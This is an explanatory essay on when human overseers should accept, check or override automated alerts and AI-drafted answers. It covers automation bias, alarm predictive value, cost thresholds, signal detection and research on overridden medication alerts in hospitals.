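# When expert overseers should distrust automated measurements, and when distrust is itself the failure

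## The overseer's choice: accept, check or override

In human oversight of automation, a machine produces an automated verdict, such as a reading, alert, score or answer, and a person, the overseer, decides what to do about it. Nurses do this with patient monitors, pilots with collision warnings, doctors with AI diagnoses, and many office workers now do it with text drafted by a language model. The overseer can accept the verdict, check it, or override it by acting against it or ignoring it. Researchers in aviation, shipping and process control studied this choice long before people supervised chatbots, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

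Two invented cases show how the choice goes wrong. On a night ward, an oxygen alarm sounds for the fourteenth time, after a loose finger clip caused the first thirteen alarms. The nurse, busy with another patient's drugs, silences it from the desk, but this time the patient's oxygen has fallen. In an insurer's office, a reviewer approves answers that an AI system drafts for customers. She has read two hundred this week, and all were fine. According to the next one, the policy covers flood damage, and it cites a clause by number. She approves it without opening the policy and so misses that the clause excludes floods.

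The nurse rejected a right verdict and the reviewer followed a wrong one. With the two happier possibilities added, there are four outcomes:

| | Overseer follows the verdict | Overseer overrides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | Correct acceptance | Mistaken override (the nurse) |
| **Verdict wrong** | Mistaken acceptance (the reviewer) | Justified override |

Both women had reasonable grounds for their choices, since thirteen false alarms are evidence about the fourteenth and two hundred good answers are evidence about the next. But both skipped a quick check. Checking has no column of its own because it only postpones the choice, and afterwards the overseer still has to accept or override. A check helps only if it is independent, meaning that it does not share the verdict's source of error. With the loose clip, an independent check would have been to look at the patient's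 face rather than to reread the number from the same clip.

An override can be justified and still turn out to be wrong. Suppose the nurse had found the patient awake and a good colour, put a fresh sensor on the other hand, got a normal reading and then silenced the alarm. If the patient collapsed an hour later, and it emerged that the first sensor had caught a brief early dip, her override would still have been justified by the evidence she had. A good outcome would not justify silencing the alarm without looking at the patient. Experimenters usually cannot make this distinction, or do not need to, because they know the correct answer and score people against it. The experimental figures below are all scored by outcome.

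### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley described both failures in 1997. They used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They blamed much of this disuse on false alarms, and argued that designers often trade false alarms against missed hazards without considering how rare the hazard is.

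In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue for appropriate reliance, meaning that people should depend on automation as much as its capabilities justify and no more. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on it too much, failing to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators relied on it too little, rejecting automated controllers and so undermining their benefits. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it.

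*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI systems, still treats matching reliance to capability as a primary obstacle and cites both of these older works on this point.

Automation bias, which is narrower than misuse, is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking because the machine has raised no alert. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe operators' apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in computerised decision support. Not every mistaken acceptance is automation bias. If the policy document had contained a misprint, the insurer's reviewer could have checked everything in front of her and still passed a wrong answer.

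### What an alert is worth

Whether the nurse should have responded to the alarm depends partly on the machine and partly on the ward. At a given setting, the machine has a sensitivity, which is the share of real hazards that set off an alert (the rest are misses), and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set one off. The base rate depends on where the machine is used. It is the share of all cases that involve the hazard or error, whether or not they set off an alert. For someone reviewing AI answers, it is the share of answers that contain a mistake.

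A person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. The measure of this is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, which depends on the monitor's sensitivity, its specificity and how common emergencies are among the patients. Moving a monitor from intensive care to a ward of recovering patients lowers its positive predictive value, even though the device is unchanged, because the ward has fewer emergencies to detect and more healthy people who can set off false alarms.

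People regularly confuse this quantity with sensitivity, even after training. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard example of breast screening. A mammogram may detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Physicians asked for this 7% figure often give the sensitivity instead. Psychologists call the underlying habit base rate neglect.

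Writers on alarms sometimes use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is usually much larger than the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, the chance that a given alarm is false may be well over one half, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Such a system might still give no alert for the great majority of harmless pairs of aircraft. Designers typically choose a low alert threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and when real conflicts are rare, the false alerts can outnumber the true ones.

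An alarm's silence also has a predictive value, but this makes the alarm look more reliable than it is when hazards are rare, because nearly every silence is then correct, however poor the alarm's sensitivity. Even a disconnected alarm's silences would nearly all be correct. An overseer who has never known an alarm to miss an emergency has therefore learned rather little about whether it would catch the next one.

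### Acting on a warning, relaxing in silence

An alarm system asks two things of the people around it: to act when it sounds and to get on with other work when it does not. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, named the first response compliance and the second reliance. (The second word is awkward, because most research on AI advice uses "reliance" for following a machine's output of any kind. Next to "compliance" it has Meyer's narrower meaning.)

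The two kinds of machine error, false alarms and misses, should affect different responses. A false alarm can happen only when the alarm sounds, so it is a reason to distrust the alarm when it sounds. People then respond later or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the decline in appropriate responses lasts, it becomes alert fatigue. A miss can happen only when the alarm is silent, so an overseer who has discovered a few will keep checking the raw readings and give less attention to other things that need it. On this reasoning, misses are no reason to ignore the alarm when it does sound.

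Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how separate compliance and reliance are. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter worked unaided. The others had a spoken alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms (32 over 80 trials, with no misses) or prone to misses (32 over 80 trials, with no false alarms), and they knew which kind of error to expect.

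With the perfect aid, students responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds on average. With the miss-prone aid they took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not visibly reduce compliance. With the false-alarm-prone aid they took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that unaided students needed to notice the same failures. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the delay apparently came from checking the gauge before believing the alarm.

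When an aid never misses, its users can rely completely on its silence. Yet students whose aid never missed but gave false alarms steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even in trials with no alert, because they were watching a gauge they didn't need to watch. False alarms therefore damaged students' responses to both alerts and silence, while misses damaged only their response to silence. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to see the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing between types of error.

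Designers should not simply raise the threshold, because doing so can increase misses. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a flight-like tracking task and a traffic display whose alerts were right about 75% of the time. In one experiment, the alert produced ten misses and ten false alarms in a run of 80 aircraft; in the other, it produced four misses and sixteen false alarms. The second setting lowered compliance but improved the pilots' accuracy and tracking. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses seem to be the more harmful error and that some extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid them.

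The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sixteen false alarms with four misses is a milder imbalance than thirty-two false alarms with no misses. Both laboratories also staged a hazard in about half of all cases, far more often than hazards occur in any ward or cockpit. With rarer hazards, the same threshold would produce far more false alerts for each true one, and the favorable trade-off that Wickens and Colcombe found could easily become unfavorable.

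### Telling cases apart

Overseers can trust too much or too little, so they need the right amount of trust overall. They also need to tell which answers to trust, which is harder. A reviewer who knows that an AI system gets one answer in ten wrong could reject every tenth answer without reading it. Her rejection rate would match the system's error rate, but she would be useless as a reviewer because she hadn't checked which answers were wrong.

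Lee and See had terms for what she lacks. "Calibration" is the match between trust and capability. "Resolution" is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" is whether trust follows the particular function and moment instead of the machine as a whole. From here on, "calibrated trust" covers all three and means relying on a machine, case by case, as much as its reliability in such cases warrants.

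The override rate, the share of verdicts that an overseer overrides, cannot show whether the overseer can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* with ten yes-or-no decisions, of which an AI system gets seven right. An overseer who overrides the three wrong verdicts ends up with all ten decisions correct, while one who overrides three right verdicts ends up with only four. The override rate is 30% in both cases, the same as the system's error rate. An overseer who picks three verdicts at random can expect to be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for accepting everything. Random overrides lower the expected accuracy of any system that beats chance on yes-or-no decisions.

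Extreme override rates do carry some information. By the same analysis, anyone who overrides more than a fifth of the verdicts of a 90% accurate machine will be less accurate than the machine, however well they choose which verdicts to override. Someone who never overrides adds nothing to the accuracy of the decisions. If the machine's accuracy is known, an override rate can therefore show in some cases that an overseer is doing badly, but it cannot show that one is doing well.

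Raising or lowering people's trust across the board does not help much either. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had 20 doctors diagnose written cases, see the advice of a simulated AI system, decide again, learn the correct answer and then rate their trust in the system. The analysis covers only the cases in which doctor and system disagreed at first. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. They had some ability to tell the two apart, accepting right diagnoses more often than wrong ones throughout, but higher trust went with more mistaken acceptances and fewer mistaken overrides. The study is small and correlational, so it does not settle whether trust caused the behaviour.

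Decision aids can produce the same trade-off. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites work in which explanations that argued both for and against an answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. The explanations would have looked like a success if only the wrong answers people accepted had been counted.

Much of the research has measured the wrong thing for this purpose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI system and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure reflects whether the advice was good. Trust ratings are no better, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. More surprisingly, in an older experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a questionnaire about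 complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

A better method asks people to decide before they see the machine's advice and again afterwards. When the two initially disagree, researchers measure how often people keep a correct answer when the machine is wrong, and how often they switch to the machine's answer when it is right. They exclude cases of initial agreement because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed was relying on the machine. Twenty of the 22 experiments used some version of this procedure, but 20 of the 22 tested lay people rather than professionals.

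In ordinary work, people seldom make a first guess before seeing the machine's recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions reach the person with the recommendation already attached, and that asking for a first guess may anchor the final answer. A hospital can easily count the alerts its staff dismissed last month, but somebody has to follow up on the patients to learn which dismissals were justified.

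## Calculating when to accept, check or override

Whether to act on an alert depends on how likely it is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be. An overseer will rarely work this out at the bedside, but a hospital or an insurer can do it in advance for a whole class of alerts.

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns doctors of dangerous drug reactions. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 1% of prescriptions are dangerous. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those set off an alert. So do 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The doctors see 1,085 alerts, of which 95 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 8.8%.

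Better software helps less than one might expect when the danger is rare. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a detector catches 99% of hazards with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, about 49 out of 50 alerts are still false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) say in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that low predictive values are common even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made the same point about collision warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

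### The cost threshold

The prescribing alert is wrong about ten times in eleven, which sounds like a good reason to ignore it. But suppose that responding to a false alert costs F (a useful drug withheld, and time spent finding another) and that ignoring a true one costs M. If the alert has probability p of being true, heeding it costs (1 − p) × F on average and overriding it costs p × M. Heeding is cheaper when p is above a threshold, p*:

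p* = F / (F + M)

M covers only the harm that heeding the alert would have prevented, not harm the patient would have suffered anyway.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false response, the threshold p* is 1/21, or 4.8%. The alert has an 8.8% chance of being right, which is above that threshold, so the doctor should heed it. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, p* is 1/6, or 16.7%, and she should override it. The software gives 10.4 false alerts for each true one, so heeding its alerts is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 10.4 times as bad as a false response.

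Two hospitals could therefore treat the same alert in opposite ways and both be right. Even a high override rate for medication alerts is hard to judge without some estimate of the harm done by a miss and by a false response. At a ratio of 5 to 1, if doctors have no other information, the correct override rate is 100%, and the hospital should reset the alert or switch it off. In a cockpit, p* can be close to zero because a miss may lead to a collision, while a false response may mean only a short climb.

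The same rule works for someone reviewing AI answers, with p as the probability that an answer is wrong and F as the loss from rejecting a good one. The rule needs F because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who faced no limit or penalty on false alarms could detect every error by rejecting everything.

If a set of alerts all have the same chance of being true, and the overseer knows nothing more about any of them, the rule is to heed all of them or none. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews earlier experiments in which most participants instead matched probabilities, responding to roughly 80% of alarms when told that 80% were true. In one of those experiments, only about 10% of participants used an all-or-none strategy. Matching increases the average loss.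 For the prescribing alert, if a missed true alert counts as 20 times as bad as a false response, heeding every alert causes an average loss per alert equal to 0.91 of a false response, while heeding a random 8.8% of them, the share that are true, raises it to 1.68.

### What the overseer knows about the case

Doctors usually have other information about the patient. Suppose the patient has taken the drug before without harm, as have 20% of patients with true alerts and 80% of patients with false ones. The likelihood ratio of this cue, its frequency among true alerts divided by its frequency among false ones, is 1/4. Such patients account for 19 of the 95 true alerts and 792 of the 990 false ones, so an alert for one of them is true in 19 of 811 cases, or about 2.3%. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so an override is justified even if overriding a true alert is 20 times as bad as accepting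 a false one.

It is quicker to work in odds. The odds that the alert is true are 95 to 990, and multiplying them by 1/4 gives the new odds. A much weaker cue would have been enough, because the initial 8.8% was not far above the threshold. At 20 to 1, any likelihood ratio below about 0.52 favours an override.

The absence of the cue is also evidence. Among patients with no record of tolerating the drug, 76 alerts are true and 198 are false, so an alert is about 28% likely to be true, and the doctor should heed it at either cost ratio. Overriding every alert looked right at 5 to 1 only because the calculation combined patients who had such a record with patients who didn't.

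The ratio of 1/4 is an assumption for the example. Estimating a cue's actual ratio requires comparing how often it accompanies true alerts with how often it accompanies false ones. A doctor's feeling that the patient "looks fine" may have a ratio close to 1.

### The value of a check

The doctor can often check further before deciding whether to heed or override the alert. If a false response counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 20, then with no cue and no check, heeding the alert gives an average loss of 0.91 and overriding it gives 1.75. A perfect check would prevent both errors. Since heeding is the better option without a check, a perfect check is worth up to about 0.91 of the loss from one false response. If a false response wastes half an hour, the doctor could spend 27 minutes on a perfect check and still do better than by heeding the alert unchecked.

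Real checks are worth less than perfect ones, and rereading the same warning on the same screen is worth nothing. A check that recognises 90% of the true alerts and clears 90% of the false ones is worth about 0.65, provided that its errors are unrelated to the software's. If the time spent checking adds a tenth of the harm of a miss whenever the danger is real, that value falls by 0.18.

For the patient who has tolerated the drug before, overriding is better than heeding, with an average loss of 0.47 against 0.98. But a perfect check would reduce the loss from overriding by up to 0.47, so quickly looking up the previous dose may be better than either.

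Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) formalizes this choice for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify the test. Above the upper one, it is likely enough to treat without testing. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a current reference for clinicians, still uses this scheme. For the prescribing alert, assume that wrongly overriding is 20 times as bad as wrongly heeding, and that a perfect check is 0.2 times as bad as wrongly heeding. The doctor should then override without checking if the alert has less than a 1% chance of being right, heed without checking if the chance is above 80%, and check in between. She should therefore check both the 8.8% alert and the 2.3%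 alert.

The insurer's reviewer can use the same arithmetic. If one AI answer in 50 is wrong, and passing a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, she should accept an answer she can't check. On average, accepting does 0.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection (20/50), so opening the policy document to check is worthwhile if the effort is a smaller loss than that.

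A check is most useful when p, the chance that an alert is true, is exactly at the threshold between accepting and overriding, because deciding without a check carries the most expected harm there. If missing a true alert is 20 times as bad as acting on a false one, that threshold is 4.8%. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, but the threshold is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad.

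Four experiments with 256 participants varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms, and half or fewer were true, most left a substantial number unanswered. They did this much less when they had access to the underlying data, even when checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks affected the result. Some of what looks like stubborn distrust of alarms may come from having no way to check them.

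### Why designers choose sensitive alarms

The designer of an alarm has to choose a threshold before any particular case arises. The standard model for this choice is signal detection theory, in which evidence lies on a single scale and the readings from harmless and hazardous cases overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes. Only evidence with less overlap between the two groups can reduce missed disease and false alarms at the same time.

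They also give illustrative figures for breast cancer. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5%, they might detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. If they act at 2%, the figures might be 95% and 50%. Under the cost rule, 5% is the right threshold if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false positive, and 2% is right if it is 49 times as bad. In a clinic where 5% of the women examined have cancer, moving from 5% to 2% would add 38 false positives for each extra cancer found. That makes sense for someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, but not for someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad.

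A sensitive setting also warns people earlier, which gives designers a reason to choose it beyond their greater concern about misses. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is more likely to prove unnecessary, sometimes because the situation changes and the hazard disappears without any action. Even a sensor that works perfectly can produce this kind of false alarm.

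### A human and an alarm in series

A designer may also choose a sensitive setting because a person can filter out the false alerts. The alarm then screens every case and the person checks only those it flags, so the two work as detectors in series.

The table compares two settings of the same prescribing software, assuming that readings from harmless and dangerous prescriptions form two bell curves of equal width. It totals the errors over 10,000 prescriptions, counting each false response as 1 and each miss as 20. The careful doctor recognises 90% of true alerts and dismisses 90% of false ones, and her errors are unrelated to the software's.

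| Setting | Dangerous prescriptions flagged, of 100 | Harmless prescriptions flagged, of 9,900 | Cost if doctors heed every alert | Cost if a careful doctor checks every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 82 | 220 | 580 | 546 |
| Sensitive | 95 | 990 | 1,090 | 389 |

If doctors heeded every alert, the strict setting would be the best possible one, at roughly half the cost of the sensitive setting. When a careful doctor checks the alerts, the sensitive setting is better than the strict one, because she can dismiss most of the false alerts but never sees a dangerous prescription that the software failed to flag.

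Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, established the general result that the best threshold for an alarm alone is not the best one for the alarm and its human monitor together. They modelled the two as detectors whose noisy information partly overlaps, and found that their joint performance depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacts with the way the human monitors. Designers usually optimise the alarm by itself, but Sorkin and Woods found that they could gain a lot by setting its threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

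Workload matters because the sensitive setting in the table produces 783 more alerts to check. Its advantage disappears if each check costs more than a fifth of a false response, or if the doctor gets worse at checking. If 1,085 alerts tire her until she recognises only 70% of the true ones, the cost rises to about 770, well above the cost of the strict setting when she isn't tired. Wickens and Colcombe, citing Sorkin and Woods, warn that a human with an alarm may do better than a human alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. The careful doctor in the table does better with a higher rate, but only while she stays careful.

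Some overseers watch for problems themselves instead of waiting for an alarm. Allendoerfer, Pai and Friedman-Berg (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection in Air Traffic Control Alert Situations*, describe controllers and their alerting systems as watching the same traffic at the same time and independently. An overseer who works this way can catch what the alarm misses, but has to adjust how much evidence to require according to whether the alarm sounds. With the prescribing figures and 20-to-1 costs, a doctor without software should act on evidence that is at least 5 times as likely if the prescription is dangerous as if it is harmless. If she has the software and it gives an alert, this threshold falls to about 0.5, so she should act unless her own evidence is more than about twice as likely if the prescription is harmless. If the software gives no alert, the threshold rises to 89.

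People seem to adjust by less than this. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises earlier research suggesting that operators shift their standard of evidence to favour the machine's answer, but not far enough. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), participants partly adapted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Adjusting too little makes people underuse good alarms and overuse bad ones.

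### Where the calculation fails

The base rate is often the least certain number in the calculation. With harms weighted 20 to 1, the prescribing alert is worth heeding only if more than about 0.52% of prescriptions are dangerous. The example assumed 1%, so if the true rate were half that, the decision would reverse. Records of harm are a poor guide to the rate, because doctors who heed the alert prevent harm that would otherwise have been recorded. The rate also differs between wards and patients, so a hospital-wide average may be wrong for all of them.

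The harms of misses and false alarms raise a different problem, because they fall on different people. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time, while a miss harms the patient. A manufacturer may be blamed for an alarm that stayed silent but bear none of the burden of the thousand that interrupted somebody's work. Each could apply the formula correctly and get a different p*. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that it is often unclear whether the trade-off in use reflects the values of the people affected, and that decision makers are often unable or reluctant to state their trade-off, or unaware that they have one. The formula cannot determine whose harms should count, but it can help reveal a disagreement. Someone who overrides an 8.8% alert with no further evidence is acting as though a miss were less than 10.4 times as bad as a false response, and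 a patient can be asked whether that seems right.

The most easily overlooked mistake is counting evidence that the machine has already used. Multiplying the odds by a cue's likelihood ratio is valid only if the machine has not already used that cue. If the prescribing software takes past prescriptions into account, a doctor who lowers the odds because the patient tolerated the drug before is counting the same fact twice. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its impact and distorts the probability.

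A check is also weaker when it relies on the same evidence as the measurement it checks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models independent sources as adding to the precision of the evidence about an error. If one source misses 36% of errors with the false alarm rate held at 5%, adding a second, equally precise and independent source reduces the misses to about 12%, but adding one that repeats the first source's mistakes leaves them at 36%.

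This matters for people who review AI answers, a task that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats as signal detection. If a reviewer reads a fluent answer before asking herself whether it seems right, the answer helps to shape her judgement. Her agreement with it then deserves a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than she is likely to give it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human and AI judgements separately before combining them, and reports that this improves accuracy.

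## Judging whether an overridden medication alert was rightly overridden

The prescribing alert in the last section was invented. Real alerts appear when a doctor orders a drug electronically and the software finds a recorded allergy, an interaction with another drug, an unusual dose, or a patient whose age or kidney function makes the drug risky. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, sometimes after picking a reason from a menu. Because the software logs each choice, researchers can later review the patient's chart and judge whether the override was "appropriate" or "inappropriate", which roughly means justified or mistaken.

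### How reviewers score an override

In most studies, a group of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses uses guidelines and their own experience to write criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert. Two reviewers then read the charts and score the overrides independently, and a third person settles disagreements. A few teams also follow the patients to look for harm.

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) gives clear criteria. Overriding an allergy alert was a mistake if the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and nobody was desensitising the patient to it. Overriding a kidney alert was a mistake if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the doctor had not adjusted the dose.

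Another of its criteria is more questionable because it can judge an override by its outcome. If a patient was continuing a drug from home, the override counted as a mistake when the chart recorded a possible bad reaction during the hospital stay. A reasonable override could therefore count as a mistake because of a reaction that began afterward.

Reviewers usually report their agreement as kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (McCoy, 2010), two kidney specialists judged whether kidney alerts should have appeared. They agreed on 85% of the alerts they both saw, but kappa was only 0.46. One verdict was much more common than the other, so the two would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

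Most studies of overrides report much higher kappas. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found values from 0.79 to 0.97 in their systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. These values suggest that the reviewers were consistent, but not that their judgments were right, because reviewers can agree while applying a bad rule.

### Why the results vary so much

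Poly and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study, and that reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The spread within a single type of alert is often just as wide:

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
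| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

These ranges come from the individual studies in the review. Some differ in the review's abstract, including the low for appropriate allergy overrides (63.4%) and the high for interactions (95%).

A newer meta-analysis of drug-drug interaction alerts alone, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed's *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (a preprint submitted to a journal in November 2025), found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

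A range like that must partly reflect differences in what reviewers count as a mistake, though doctors in one hospital may well be better than doctors in another. The "Inaccurate warning" study counted an interaction override as mistaken if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare that harm was. By that standard, all 15 of the interaction overrides in the study were mistaken.

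Pharmacists at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium routinely review overrides of very severe interaction alerts, and contact the doctor only if they think the interaction matters for that patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pharmacists made a recommendation for 453 of 14,320 overrides, or 3.2%. A Leuven pharmacist could easily have accepted some of the 15 overrides that were judged inappropriate in the other study.

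The Leuven alerts also show why so many overrides can be right. Half of them concerned prescriptions for two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The software checked seven days before and after each prescription, so switching a patient from one anticoagulant to another set off an alert even if the patient never took both at once. Doctors overrode 92.2% of these alerts. When pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of the overrides, they found both drugs still on order in 88 cases, and the doctors accepted their advice in all 88. Even if about 99% of such overrides are right, they may still be worth checking because taking two anticoagulants together can cause bleeding.

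The share of overrides judged appropriate can also depend on the alerts themselves. Poly and colleagues include two studies of intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one from before the hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system and one from after. Reviewers judged 27% of the kidney alert overrides appropriate in the first study and 87.5% in the second. The increase probably came more from the change in alerts than from better judgment by doctors. The hospital had tailored its old kidney alerts carefully, while about half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and most of those were clinically unimportant.

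### Do mistaken overrides harm patients?

The later Boston study is the most detailed attempt to connect overrides with harm. It ran in six intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017. Clinicians saw 24,231 alerts of five types and overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers kept only the alerts that a pilot study had suggested were important, which left 2,448 overrides during 712 hospital stays. Two pharmacists scored each override and judged 81.6% appropriate.

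The patient received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. For these, the researchers searched the chart entries from the period when the drug was on order for harm specific to the alert. Two reviewers, who did not know how the pharmacists had scored the override, then decided whether the drug had caused harm. They found 56 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine). The published rates were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and a score of organ failure, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

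This looks like strong evidence that the pharmacists' criteria identified dangerous decisions, but the headline rates need some unpicking. Poly and colleagues list the rates separately for each type of alert:

| Alert type | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
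| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |

The unweighted averages of the two columns are 16.5 and 2.74, which match the published figures. The 21 overrides of alerts about older patients therefore seem to have counted as much towards the headline figures as roughly 1,800 interaction overrides, which makes 16.5% a poor estimate of the risk from a typical inappropriate override. The difference between the columns does not depend on this averaging, since the rate is higher after inappropriate overrides in every row. For interactions, by far the largest group, it is 5.7 times as high.

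The confidence interval around the sixfold figure, 4.63 to 7.71, also looks too narrow. With 56 events, the usual formula cannot give an interval narrower than about 3.6 to 10.4.

The definition of an event matters more. Reviewers rated only four of the 56 events as definitely due to the drug, and the other 52 might have had another cause. At least 36 of the 56 were long QTc intervals, which are measured on a heart tracing and raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The study counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event, whether or not the patient had symptoms.

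When scoring an override, the pharmacists also considered the patient's QTc interval before the drug. A patient whose interval was already long would presumably be more likely to have the override scored as a mistake, and also more likely to pass 500 milliseconds with or without the new drug. Adjusting for age, sex and organ failure would not correct for this. In the study's one life-threatening event, a patient whose interval was 535 milliseconds on admission had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. The patient died a few days later. Reviewers called the event possibly related to the override.

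So the criteria probably pick out riskier situations, but it is much less clear how much of the harm the doctors would have prevented by heeding the alerts.

Evidence is thin when harm is rare, as a companion study shows. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, examined 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts in the same hospital's intensive care units and judged 88.8% appropriate. They report 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. These rates cover only overrides after which the patient received the drug, and they come from one event among 20 inappropriate overrides and ten among 791 appropriate ones. If events were unrelated to whether an override was judged appropriate, at least one of the eleven would still fall among those 20 about a quarter of the time.

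Patients in that study received the drug after only 12.6% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 62.9% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers may have caught the errors. When events are counted per override instead of per drug given, the rates are 0.6 per 100 for inappropriate overrides and 0.8 for appropriate ones, so the inappropriate ones no longer look more dangerous. They were still mistakes, and they might have caused more harm in a hospital with fewer pharmacists.

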